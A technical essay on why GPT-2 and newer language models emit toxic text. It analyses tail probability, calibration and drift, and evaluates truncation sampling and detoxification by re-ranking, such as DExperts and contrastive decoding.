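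Those 200 tokens are 0.4% of the vocabulary, and probably the part least likely to include a slur. If the model gives them too little probability in total, it must give other tokens too much, but the extra could go to moderately common words such as "kitchen". The plot can't show whether any of it goes to swear words.

The correlation doesn't help either, because it cannot detect the simplest kind of flattening. Suppose a model took a tenth of every token's probability and shared it equally among all 50,257 tokens. A token with frequency $f_i$ would then have an average probability of $0.9f_i + 0.1/50{,}257$. This is a linear function of $f_i$, so the correlation would be exactly 1. The most common tokens also dominate the calculation, so GPT-2 could give a rare slur ten times its proper probability without visibly changing the correlation.

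Xu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-2's average probabilities and token frequencies in the 130,000 texts that it had written after toxic prompts. This deliberately toxic collection matched GPT-2's averages almost as well as WebText did.

The paper does not state which contexts the averages cover. If GPT-2 was predicting tokens in WebText passages, an average flatter than WebText's token frequencies would be an error by the model. If the contexts were story prompts and their continuations, even a perfect model's averages would differ from those frequencies, because stories and web pages use different words.

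### Averages that training forces to match

In one common kind of model, a flat average would be a sign of unfinished training. Many classifiers add a bias to each score, a number that is the same in every context and that training adjusts separately for each token. Write the score of token $i$ in context $c$ as $s_i(c) + b_i$, where $b_i$ is the bias. Training minimises the log-loss, which is the average of $-\ln P_c(x_c)$ over all positions in the training text, where $x_c$ is the token that actually came next. The derivative of this loss $L$ with respect to one bias is

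$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \bar P(i) - f_i$$

where $\bar P(i)$ is the model's average probability for the token and $f_i$ is its frequency in the text. If the average for "moron" were higher than the word's frequency, the derivative would be positive, and a slightly lower bias would reduce the loss. At the minimum every derivative is zero, so the average equals the frequency for every token.

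Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) prove a more general version in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. For any numerical property of a text, a parameter can be added to the model that makes texts with more of that property more or less likely. When training sets this parameter to minimise log-loss, the property's average under the model equals its average in real text, because if the averages differed, changing the parameter would lower the loss.

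GPT-2 has no separate bias for each token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, set out what it has instead. GPT-2 condenses the context into a list of numbers called the hidden state, $z_c$, and adds one shared bias vector $b$ of the same length. It then multiplies the sum by a vector $w_i$ that belongs to token $i$:

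$$u_i(c) = w_i \cdot (z_c + b)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives a weaker condition than before:

$$\sum_i \bigl(\bar P(i) - f_i\bigr)\, w_i = 0$$

In GPT-2 Large the hidden state has 1,280 entries, so this gives 1,280 equations for 50,257 tokens. The averages can differ from the frequencies in about 49,000 independent ways without violating any of these equations. For example, a surplus for one rare token can cancel a shortfall for others with similar vectors.

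Training also adjusts the token vectors, and the product $w_i \cdot b$ acts much like a bias for token $i$. But GPT-2 uses the same vector to read a token and to predict it, so training can't change one token's overall probability without side effects. The averages may therefore come close to the frequencies, but the equations don't guarantee a match or imply that any errors will make the distribution flatter rather than sharper.

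### How close GPT-2's averages come

Kobayashi and colleagues had GPT-2 predict every token in 5,000 passages from the test portion of OpenWebText, averaged the predicted distributions, and compared the result with word frequencies in that corpus. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. They then repeated the comparison after deleting the shared bias vector.

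| Model | Divergence, intact | Divergence without the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the vector, rare words gained probability and frequent words lost it, so the average distribution moved closer to uniform. The vector therefore makes the distribution less flat, and its effect is largest in the smallest model. Removing it from GPT-2 Large, the version Xu and colleagues tested, makes little difference.

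The divergence of 0.14 for the intact models is harder to interpret, because it measures how far a model is from the corpus frequencies but not whether the model is flatter. The figure is consistent with a good deal of flattening. If a model moved 13% of its probability away from the corpus frequencies and spread it evenly over the vocabulary, it would diverge from those frequencies by at most 0.14. But errors unrelated to flatness could produce the same figure. Some of the divergence may also come from using OpenWebText in place of GPT-2's real training data, which would affect all four models alike.

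Kobayashi and colleagues also had GPT-2 write text with the vector weakened rather than deleted, which flattens the distribution a little. With top-p sampling, which cuts off the tail, halving the vector in GPT-2 Large made the text more varied and very slightly more like human writing (0.91 instead of 0.90 on MAUVE, a measure of that resemblance). With full sampling, which keeps the tail, weakening the vector made the text worse. This fits the idea that GPT-2's unmodified distribution is already flat enough, or too flat.

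Holtzman and colleagues compared text generated by GPT-2 Large with human text. They gave the model the openings of web documents it had not seen in training and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. One of their measures was the Zipf coefficient, which describes how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest. A lower coefficient means a flatter distribution.

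| Text | Zipf coefficient | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.93 | 12.38 |
| Full sampling | 0.93 | 22.73 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.96 | 10.25 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.95 | 13.13 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.96 | 6.88 |

Full sampling matched the human coefficient to two decimal places. Holtzman and colleagues saw a slight overuse of rare words when they plotted the frequencies, but it was too small to change the coefficient. By this measure, GPT-2's word distribution is hardly flatter than that of human writers, and the other methods make it steeper than in human text. However, the coefficient doesn't measure which words are rare. If you swapped the frequencies of slurs and botanical terms in a human text, its coefficient would stay the same.

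### Too flat at single steps

The perplexities in the same table differ far more. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of $-\ln P$ over the tokens in a text, and you can think of it as the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at a typical step. GPT-2's perplexity is about 12 on human text and about 23 on text it sampled itself. GPT-2 thus uses common and rare words about as often as people do, but in places where they are less predictable.

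Two separate things contribute to this flatness. One is present even when a person has written all of the preceding text. GPT-2 can't adjust each token's bias, but it can multiply all its scores by a common factor, by scaling up the last layer's settings. The derivative of the loss with respect to that factor must also be zero at the minimum, and after some rearranging this gives

$$\text{average of } \Bigl(-\sum_i P_c(i)\ln P_c(i)\Bigr) = \text{average of } \bigl(-\ln P_c(x_c)\bigr)$$

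The left side is the model's average entropy and the right side is its log-loss, so a fully trained model is, on average, exactly as uncertain as its prediction errors justify.

The log-loss is itself the sum of two parts: the entropy of the true next-token probabilities, which no model can avoid, and the divergence between those probabilities and the model's. It follows that

$$\text{model's entropy} = \text{text's entropy} + \text{divergence}$$

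The divergence is never negative and is zero only for a perfect model, so any imperfect model that has reached this minimum must have flatter single-step distributions than its training text, averaged over the text. For example, the model that did not detect the neighbour's tone has a perplexity of 1.97, both in its own predictions and on the text. A model that detected the tone would have a perplexity of 1.35, and the first model's extra spread comes entirely from failing to distinguish the two contexts.

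Nobody knows the size of this effect for GPT-2, because nobody knows the true probabilities of English text. However, in Garcés Arias and colleagues' tests, 8.0% of the tokens that people chose fell outside the nucleus at p = 0.9, in the tail, to which the model assigns 10% of the probability or somewhat less. In human-written contexts, then, the tail as a whole has only slightly more probability than it should. But the model spreads this probability over thousands of tokens because it can't identify the few that suit the context.

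Generation also flattens the distribution. After an odd token, GPT-2's next distribution tends to be flatter, which makes another odd token more likely. Braverman and colleagues measured this over long texts and found that GPT-2's entropy began near its log-loss and rose as it generated more text. Its perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own. Three other models, including two of an older type called LSTMs, drifted in the same direction, with the smallest increase being from 28.1 to 34.7.

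Braverman and colleagues also show why low loss doesn't prevent this drift. Training measures the error on each token when the text before it is correct. In the worst case, the effect of small per-token errors on generated text grows roughly with the square root of the text's length. GPT-2's jump from 12 options to 23 in Holtzman and colleagues' 200-token passages is probably mostly drift, because its own entropy in human-written contexts should correspond to about 12 options if training brought its loss close to the minimum. At p = 0.95 the figure for generated text was only 13, so removing the last 5% of the probability at each step prevented nearly all of the increase.

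### Rare sentences and malformed ones

With real language, researchers can't check whether a model gives a particular rare sentence too much probability. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore constructed languages whose probabilities they knew. They trained a model with GPT-2 Medium's design on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText and treated its output as a language, so they could compute the exact probability of any sentence in it. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and tested them on 500,000 others.

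The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences. Some underestimation was inevitable. If you draw sentences from a language and average the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the true one, the result is the negative of a divergence, so it is below zero for every imperfect model. It is more informative that the error grew as sentences became rarer, and that the models didn't compensate by overestimating common sentences.

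LeBrun and colleagues used damaged text to find where the missing probability had gone. They made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. A few changes turned the models' underestimates of probability into fairly accurate estimates, and further changes turned them into overestimates. The models also overestimated the probability of random strings of tokens. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that such models spread probability "too uniformly" over possible sequences.

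Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off. Each round used a new sample, so the models weren't just memorising a small set. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 didn't remove the error either.

An artificial language is an imperfect substitute for English. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably had less structure than a natural language, and some of its sentences barely make sense, such as "anticipating experience". But the new models had the same design as the model that defined the language, which should have made it easier to learn than English. They also did better on artificial languages with more evenly spread probabilities. Both facts suggest that the errors on real text could be larger.

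These results suggest that a flat distribution could make some toxic text rarer and other toxic text more common. The model may write rare but well-formed insults, such as a sentence calling someone a "silver spoon parasite", less often than people do. It may also too often produce malformed text, such as a recipe with a slur in the middle. LeBrun and colleagues didn't score any text for toxicity, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

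### Why training leaves probability on bad tokens

Log-loss penalizes a model much more for giving almost no probability to a token that appears than for wasting a little probability on tokens that never do. If the model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and the token then appears, the loss at that step is $-\ln(10^{-12})$, or about 27.6. If the probability were exactly zero, the loss would be infinite. Suppose the model moves 1% of its probability from sensible tokens and spreads it evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The loss rises by about 0.01 when a sensible token appears, but falls from 27.6 to about 15.4 when a surprising one does. This lowers the average loss if a surprise of this kind occurs even once in a thousand steps.

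Hewitt and colleagues turned this into a simple model of a language model. They treat its distribution in context $c$ as a mixture of the true distribution $P^*_c$ and a nearly uniform one, $Q_c$:

$$P_c(i) = \lambda_c\, P^*_c(i) + (1-\lambda_c)\, Q_c(i)$$

The number $\lambda_c$ is close to 1, and $1-\lambda_c$ is the share of probability reserved for unexpected words. Truncation is meant to remove that share. Hewitt and colleagues call the formula idealised. They also assume that this share can be smaller in contexts with many plausible continuations, and they describe this as probably their weakest assumption.

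A 5-gram model, an older kind of language model, shows what can happen when a generator draws from $Q_c$. It predicts each word by looking up which words followed the previous four in its training text, and its builders mix in a uniform distribution to avoid zero probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues sampled from one such model. It wrote a plausible medical phrase, then drew a word that had never followed the preceding four in its training text. From then on, its last four words formed a combination absent from that text, so it could draw only from the uniform distribution. The text became a string of unrelated words, including "uncle", "Volvo" and "prostate". A neural model can recover more easily because it generalises from similar contexts, but GPT-2's rising perplexity looks like a milder form of the same problem.

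Hewitt and colleagues give 0.8 as an example of a lower limit for $\lambda_c$, which would allow up to a fifth of the probability to be spread uniformly over the vocabulary. The average uniform part must be much smaller. Nearly all of it lies outside the nucleus, because the nucleus contains only a small fraction of the vocabulary. At p = 0.95 the tail holds at most 5% of the probability, and in Garcés Arias and colleagues' data human choices account for 3.9 percentage points of that. This leaves room for a uniform part of only about 1% on average.

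At 1%, a 200-token story would contain about two such tokens. If 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are toxic, as in the earlier estimate, about one story in 250 would include a toxic token from this source. This estimate covers human-written contexts, so it leaves out drift. It also leaves out cases where a model mistakenly gives an insult a high probability in a context whose tone makes one unlikely, because a uniform mixture can't represent that error.

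The mixture partly accounts for what LeBrun and colleagues found. With $\lambda_c$ at 0.99, every token of a well-formed sentence loses about 1% of its probability, so a 30-token sentence loses about a quarter, while malformed text gains probability. But the errors LeBrun and colleagues measured on long sentences were larger than the average error per token multiplied by the length, so the share of misplaced probability probably varies a lot between contexts.

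Another possible cause is the softmax bottleneck. GPT-2 Large has to produce 50,257 scores from 1,280 numbers, so it can't set each token's probability independently. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* describes this limit using a table of log-probabilities, with a row for each token and a column for each context. A model with a hidden state of length $d$ can only produce tables of rank $d+1$ or less. Every column is then a combination of at most $d+1$ basic patterns, though the true table may need many more.

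A tiny model shows how this can give probability to a word nobody would use. Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$ and the scores of "teacher", "nurse" and "moron" are $h$, $0$ and $-h$. In some context people write "teacher" half of the time, "nurse" half of the time and "moron" never. No value of $h$ produces those probabilities. The log-loss is lowest at $h \approx 0.83$:

| Word | True probability | Best the model can do |
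|---|---|---|
| teacher | 50% | 61.6% |
| nurse | 50% | 26.8% |
| moron | 0% | 11.6% |

After training, only the difference between "teacher" and "moron" is correct, at 50 points in both columns. This is the same kind of condition as the equation for GPT-2's shared bias, applied to a single context. More training would not help, because the model is already at its minimum loss.

*Closing the Curious Case* presents the bottleneck as one likely source of error among many, and its guarantee for truncation holds whatever the source. The bottleneck probably doesn't explain much of the mismatch in GPT-2's average distribution. The hidden state grows from 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small to 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, which should loosen the constraint considerably, yet Kobayashi and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.14 for both.

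### Larger and newer models

Larger models have less flat distributions at single steps in human-written text. In Kobayashi and colleagues' tests, perplexity on human text fell from 19.4 for GPT-2 Small to 11.4 for GPT-2 XL. If training matches a model's entropy to its loss, the larger model must also spread its probability less widely. These figures describe the whole distribution, so the improvement could come mostly from the head.

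Larger models drift almost as much as smaller ones. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models from four families, with 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 stories and 5,000 computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The stories came from WritingPrompts, which was also the source of Xu and colleagues' prompts. As a passage went on, log-loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising.

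Cao and colleagues defined calibration error as the gap between the two and measured how it shrinks with model size. On Wikipedia text and stories, the error in the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, shrank roughly in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.13, so a model a hundred times larger would still have about 55% of the error. In the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, size made almost no difference. On code, the newer families' exponent was about −0.35, so a model a hundred times larger would have about 20% of the error.

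Their explanation is that training on more text also exposes a model to more things that occur only once. They imagine a simple generator that goes off course whenever it draws a token that it saw exactly once in training. If the frequency of the token at rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, then after $m$ training tokens the chance of drawing such a token is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

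When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero, and more data barely helps. The stories had an $\alpha$ of 1.11, which gives an exponent of −0.10, and the code had an $\alpha$ of 1.5, which gives −0.33. Both exponents are close to the measured values. With only three datasets, the agreement could be chance, and Cao and colleagues call for tests on more datasets.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the tail in 14 models, most of which had been trained further after the base stage, which sharpens the distribution. To test whether a token was a suitable next word, they forced the model to use it, let the model finish the text with its most probable tokens, and had another model grade the result. The grades matched human judgments about 81% of the time.

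In one test, Qwen3.5-35B was writing a short story that began with "In". The next token ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded". The token ranked 35,007th, "Darth", led to a good story set in Darth Vader's castle, and the token ranked 42,273rd, "cartoons", also worked. Good and bad tokens were mixed throughout the tail, so no cut-off could separate them.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the typical distribution as too sharp at the front and too heavy in the tail. Compared with an ideal distribution, it gives too much probability to the few most likely tokens and to unsuitable ones, and too little to the suitable tokens in between. So neither "flat" nor "sharp" describes the whole distribution. In the head, each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous token's. In the tail, probabilities fall much more slowly, roughly as a power of the rank, so tens of thousands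 of tiny values add up.

But the study's ideal treats all valid answers as equally desirable, rather than weighting them as human text does. That makes sense when a user asks for random digits or a random American state, but in ordinary writing people use some words far more than others. A head that is sharper than this ideal could therefore still match the training text or even be flatter than it, so the study is better evidence about what the tail contains than about how much probability the tail should have.

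Across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, larger models ranked suitable tokens above unsuitable ones only slightly more reliably than smaller models did. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues required 80% of the tokens kept by a cut-off to be suitable, the cut-off excluded most of the good continuations, and larger models did not consistently keep more of them.

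## Whether the tail explains why output is more toxic than the training text

Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 samples of WebText, GPT-2's training text, each at most 200 tokens long, and found an average toxicity of 0.133. GPT-2's stories had the same maximum length and scored higher under every decoding method the researchers tried. Xu and colleagues used flatness to explain this difference, suggesting that the model may amplify the toxicity of its training text through draws from the tail.

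If that is the reason, the excess should disappear when the tail does. The results for top-k sampling allow a test.

### What remains without the tail

With k = 10, GPT-2 samples from only the ten most likely tokens at each step, but its stories had an average toxicity of 0.216, which is 62% above WebText. The average was 0.206 (55% above) at k = 20 and 0.209 (57% above) at k = 40. Draws from the tail can't have caused this excess, because these settings exclude the tail. Raising k from 10 to 40, which lets in less likely tokens, didn't increase the excess either.

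Top-k doesn't remove exactly the same tail as top-p, but GPT-2's stories also scored well above 0.133 at values of p below 0.9.

The tail could still add toxicity on top of this. The excess at k = 40 is 0.076, so the tail would account for half of the total excess only if stories written with full sampling scored about 0.133 + 2 × 0.076 = 0.285. Xu and colleagues show the score for full sampling only in a graph. Whatever that score is, something other than the tail must explain a large part of the gap between the stories and WebText.

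The percentages depend on how Perspective scores harmless text. If harmless text typically scored 0.10, WebText would be 0.033 above that and the stories at k = 20 would be 0.106 above it, about three times as far.

### Fiction and web pages

WebText consists largely of articles, while the prompts asked for stories, and stories contain villains, fights and quarrels. If genre explains the gap, human stories written for the same prompts should also score about 0.2. WritingPrompts includes such stories, written by Reddit users, but Xu and colleagues didn't report scores for them. Someone could still score them with Perspective before the service closes, but would have to rescore GPT-2's stories too.

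Some evidence suggests that fiction scores high for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 random sentences from BooksCorpus, a collection of novels, and found that 9.1% were toxic, compared with 4.3% of WebText documents. Sentences and whole documents aren't directly comparable, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. One passage that scored 0.84 compares the look in a man's eyes to a rapist's. It is menacing, but it doesn't contain the swear words or insults to people in the conversation that Perspective learned to detect. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on these books, produced a highly toxic text after fewer unprompted generations than the other models. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the books are the reason.

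The prompt also seems to matter more than the style a model is set to imitate. Without a prompt, CTRL in its Wikipedia setting was much less toxic than the other models. After civil prompts from the wider web, it had a 44% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, close to the 50% for CTRL in its web setting.

### Text written without a prompt

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's Gopher models, reports that unprompted samples were slightly less toxic than the training data, and that their toxicity did not rise with model size, up to 280 billion parameters. This suggests that the models did not amplify the toxicity of their training text, since you would expect to see amplification when no prompt pushes the model towards a genre.

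Two other models allow a rougher comparison. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* describes a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on C4, a web corpus filtered with a word list, which removed many pages containing insults and slurs. Without a prompt, the model had a 16% chance of producing at least one toxic text among 25, which corresponds to about 0.7% of individual texts.

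| Model | Training text | Toxic share of training documents | Toxic share of unprompted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | WebText | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| DeepMind, 1.4 billion parameters | C4 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The generated texts had at most 20 tokens, far fewer than a typical document, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. Still, neither model shows an excess close to the one in the stories.

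All three results come from top-p sampling at 0.9, so they don't rule out the tail making unprompted text more toxic. But GPT-2's stories were more toxic than WebText even without the tail, while these unprompted texts were not clearly more toxic than their training data. The prompts and genre are therefore more likely than the tail to explain the stories' extra toxicity, although the models and text lengths also differed.

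In one experiment, a model does seem to have amplified the toxicity of its training text. The DeepMind researchers trained a new model on C4 after removing every document with a toxicity score above 0.05. Given a civil prompt, this model still had a 17% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, down from 44% without the filtering. The researchers also used top-p sampling, which removed the tail. However, a long article with a low score can still quote an insult, and human raters often disagreed with high Perspective scores for models whose toxicity the researchers had strongly reduced.

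### Human and model continuations

Comparing human and model continuations of the same prompts would remove the difference in genre. *RealToxicityPrompts* contains both halves of each human sentence, but its human continuations are a poor baseline. About a third of its civil prompts come from toxic sentences, most of which must have a toxic second half. By contrast, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* reports that 4.2% of GPT-2 Small's continuations of civil prompts were toxic. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that people's continuations are toxic about eight times as often as the model's.

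The comparison by Du and colleagues has the same flaw. A fair test would use prompts chosen at random from a body of text, regardless of how toxic the text after them is. No published study seems to have done this for stories.

### Misjudged text and the effect of earlier words

Part of the excess may come from the classifier. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of machine-written text, human raters should find GPT-2's stories no more toxic than WebText. Perspective's scores match human judgements less closely on GPT-2's output than on human writing, and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* notes that Perspective was built for forum comments rather than model output.

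In that study, however, at least three people rated each continuation, and the models with higher Perspective scores generally got higher human ratings. Agreement between the scores and the ratings tended to improve with longer texts, so the scores for 200-token stories may be more reliable. Xu and colleagues applied the same length limit to WebText, so words cut off at the end should affect both sets. Misjudged text probably explains some of the excess, but there is no good estimate of how much.

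Feedback is another possibility, because a threat or an insult early in a story makes more of them likely later. In that case the first few sentences of GPT-2's stories should score about as toxic as comparable human openings, and the gap should widen towards the end. Scoring the stories in sections would test this. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because it needs an initial threat or insult to start it. Under top-k sampling, the word that starts it must be among the k most likely tokens at its step.

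The last possibility is that the head itself contains both toxic and civil ways to continue. If so, a program should be able to make the stories less toxic by choosing differently among the same k tokens, and Xu and colleagues built one that does.

### Re-ranking the likely tokens

Their method, which they call self-detoxification, uses a second model that has learned to be toxic:

1. The researchers collect the 130,000 texts that GPT-2 Large wrote in their sweep on toxic prompts.
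2. They train GPT-2 Small further on these texts. With full sampling, the resulting toxic model's stories have an average toxicity of 0.592.
3. To write a new story, GPT-2 Large computes its next-token distribution as usual, and top-k truncation keeps a set $S$ of candidates.
4. The toxic model scores the same candidates, and the ones it favours become less likely.

If $u_i$ is the original model's score for token $i$ and $v_i$ is the toxic model's, the new probability is

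$$P'(i) = \frac{e^{\alpha u_i - v_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{\alpha u_j - v_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original model's probabilities get. Xu and colleagues set it to zero to get the strongest effect, so the original model determines only which tokens are candidates. Each candidate's probability is then inversely proportional to the probability the toxic model gives it.

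In an invented example with k = 4, the original model gives "teacher", "nurse", "moron" and "poet" probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

| Token | Top-k alone | Toxic model | Re-ranked, α = 0 | Re-ranked, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 53.3% | 10% | 12.1% | 37.2% |
| nurse | 26.7% | 5% | 24.2% | 37.2% |
| moron | 13.3% | 40% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| poet | 6.7% | 2% | 60.6% | 23.3% |

Re-ranking cuts the chance of "moron" from 13.3% to 3.0%. At α = 0, it also makes "poet" the most likely word, only because the toxic model gives it a low probability. At α = 1, "moron" is just as unlikely, and the other probabilities stay closer to their original values.

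### What re-ranking achieved

On the story prompts, re-ranking reduced toxicity almost to WebText's 0.133. Xu and colleagues also reversed the method to favour tokens that are more likely under the toxic model.

| k | Top-k alone | Re-ranked against toxicity | Re-ranked towards toxicity | Diversity, top-k alone | Diversity, re-ranked against toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.216 | 0.140 | 0.240 | 54 | 83 |
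| 20 | 0.206 | 0.134 | 0.257 | 62 | 81 |
| 40 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.277 | 68 | 77 |

Re-ranking removed at least nine-tenths of the excess over WebText at each value of k. At every step it chose only from the top k tokens, as ordinary top-k sampling does. The head of GPT-2's distribution must therefore have contained less toxic ways to continue, often within the first ten tokens. A cut-off can't favor them, because it treats an insult and an equally likely compliment the same way.

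The reversed version gives the tail argument some support. As k grew from 10 to 40, toxicity rose from 0.240 to 0.277, which suggests that there are more toxic options further down the ranking. Even at k = 40, toxicity was much lower than the 0.592 that the toxic model reached on its own. Apparently, the cut-off blocked many words that the toxic model rated as likely, because they were outside GPT-2 Large's top 40. The two models differ in size and the toxic model used full sampling, so the gap isn't a clean measurement of the cut-off's effect. But it fits the idea that a cut-off keeps out many toxic words in civil contexts, even though much toxicity remains.

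The drop in toxicity is limited evidence for several reasons. With $\alpha$ at zero, decoding can easily choose the tenth most likely token over the first, so the large rise in diversity at k = 10 may partly reflect odd word choices. In one example that Xu and colleagues selected, a reply to "I want you to hit me" includes the odd phrase "the process of deciding in such a way". They used no human raters, so nobody has established whether the stories remained good or even coherent.

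The method may also lower the score by changing what the text is about. The toxic model learned from texts about sex, violence and minorities as well as from insults, so steering away from it can steer a story away from all of these. Mentions of minority groups fell by about half, from 0.030% to 0.014% on the story prompts and from 0.151% to 0.082% on toxic prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to a false association between minorities and toxicity. They describe the figures as the share of texts that contain a word from a list, but 0.030% of 5,000 stories would be one and a half stories, so the unit is unclear.

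### Keeping the original probabilities

A similar method from the same period avoids some of these problems. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined GPT-2 Large with two further models: an "expert" trained on about 1.4 million civil comments and an "anti-expert" trained on about 160,000 toxic ones. The method first applies top-p at 0.9 to GPT-2's own distribution. Each token in the nucleus then gets a new probability proportional to

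$$P(i)\left(\frac{P^+(i)}{P^-(i)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $P^+$ is the expert's probability and $P^-$ the anti-expert's. Tokens outside the nucleus stay at zero. Because $P(i)$ remains in the formula, a token that GPT-2 considers a poor fit needs strong support from the ratio to win.

With $\alpha$ = 2, the chance that at least one of 25 texts generated from a civil prompt was toxic fell from 52% to 12.8%. Ordinary GPT-2 and the modified version both used top-p sampling at 0.9, which cuts off the tail. If all prompts carried the same risk, the share of toxic texts would have fallen from 2.9% to 0.5%, so about four-fifths of the toxicity that remained after truncation was avoidable. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32, so the text became somewhat less natural by that measure.

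Liu and colleagues also had people compare pairs of texts. Raters picked DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent. The difference is modest partly because most pairs of randomly chosen continuations contain nothing toxic. The human ratings are still useful evidence because the training comments and Perspective both come from Jigsaw, so DExperts could have gotten low toxicity scores by learning Perspective's scoring patterns.

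Much of the toxicity in text from a small version of GPT-3 could be avoided by re-weighting only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Liu and colleagues were limited to those tokens because OpenAI's service revealed no others. Re-weighting them cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 from 51.5% to 11.1%.

A word in the head can be harmless and still lead to toxic text. Liu and colleagues give the example of the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The words "his" and "her" are equally harmless, but "her" is more likely to lead to violence, and the anti-expert favours it. Re-weighting can therefore prevent a toxic passage several words before anything toxic appears. Methods that ignore context achieve less. Gehman and colleagues tested one that raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount, and it reduced GPT-2 Small's chance of producing at least one toxic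 text in 25 attempts from 48% to 39% on civil prompts.

### Later versions

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* repeated the DExperts experiment in 2026 with GPT-2 Small. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero, but the modified model also had a repetition penalty that the unmodified model didn't. On prompts designed to draw out hatred without slurs, 1.5% of continuations scored as toxic. The true share is probably higher, since Perspective often misses hostility without slurs. Each text also took about two seconds to generate instead of 0.2, because DExperts runs three models.

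*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reduces this overhead by using one set of weights for both the original model and the toxic one. A learned prefix of 100 artificial tokens turns the original into its toxic version. As in DExperts, the method first applies top-p at 0.9. If $P$ and $D$ are the original and toxic probabilities within the nucleus, the new probability is proportional to $P + 5(P - D)$, with negative values set to zero. The method therefore discards any token that is at least 20% more likely under the toxic version than under the original. This acts as a second cut-off, based on a word's likely contribution to toxicity instead of its rank. With GPT-2 Large, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 11.5%, slightly below DExperts, and perplexity was only 27.5.

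More recently, Yidou-Weng and colleagues re-weighted each candidate by estimating how toxic the rest of the text would be if the model chose it. For GPT-2 Large, the chance that at least one of 25 texts was toxic fell from 25.4% to 1.5%, and generation took 14% longer. They specify a top-p of 0.9 only for separate tests on image captions, so it isn't clear how much of this reduction came from the head. The 1.5% can't be compared directly with the 12.8% for DExperts, because their starting figure is about half the 52% that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Large. The starting figures probably differ because Perspective had changed in the meantime, as Pozzobon and colleagues found with other models.

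## Toxic prompts and safety-trained models

Re-ranking works because the head of GPT-2's predictions contains both toxic and civil continuations. How much of the head is toxic depends on the text so far and the model's training. A hostile prompt moves insults up the ranking, and safety training moves them down. The same cut-off can therefore lower toxicity in one case and raise it in another.

### When toxic words are the likely ones

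Xu and colleagues also ran their sweep on the 5,000 most toxic prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*. Some of these stop just before an insult, as in "The men started swearing at me, called me". GPT-2's continuations scored more than twice as high for toxicity as its stories, and the trend reversed, with looser sampling settings producing slightly less toxic text. Xu and colleagues attribute this to toxic tokens having moved into the head of the distribution.

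A toxic prompt can reverse the effect of a cut-off. Suppose that after "You are such a piece of", a model gives "shit" a probability of 40%, "work" 20%, "trash" 12%, "garbage" 10% and "art" 8%. Thousands of other tokens share the remaining 10%, including toxic ones that total 1%. If "shit", "trash" and "garbage" also count as toxic, sampling from the full distribution produces a toxic token 63% of the time.

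| Setting | Chance of a toxic token |
|---|---|
| Full sampling | 63% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 69% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 72% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 80% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% |

Here, 10% of the tail's probability is toxic, compared with 63% of the whole distribution's, so the concentration ratio is about 0.16. Cutting off the tail removes nine harmless draws for every toxic one, which raises the probability of a toxic draw. With top-p at 0.9, that probability can rise by a factor of at most about 1.11, but this limit doesn't apply to low temperatures or greedy decoding.

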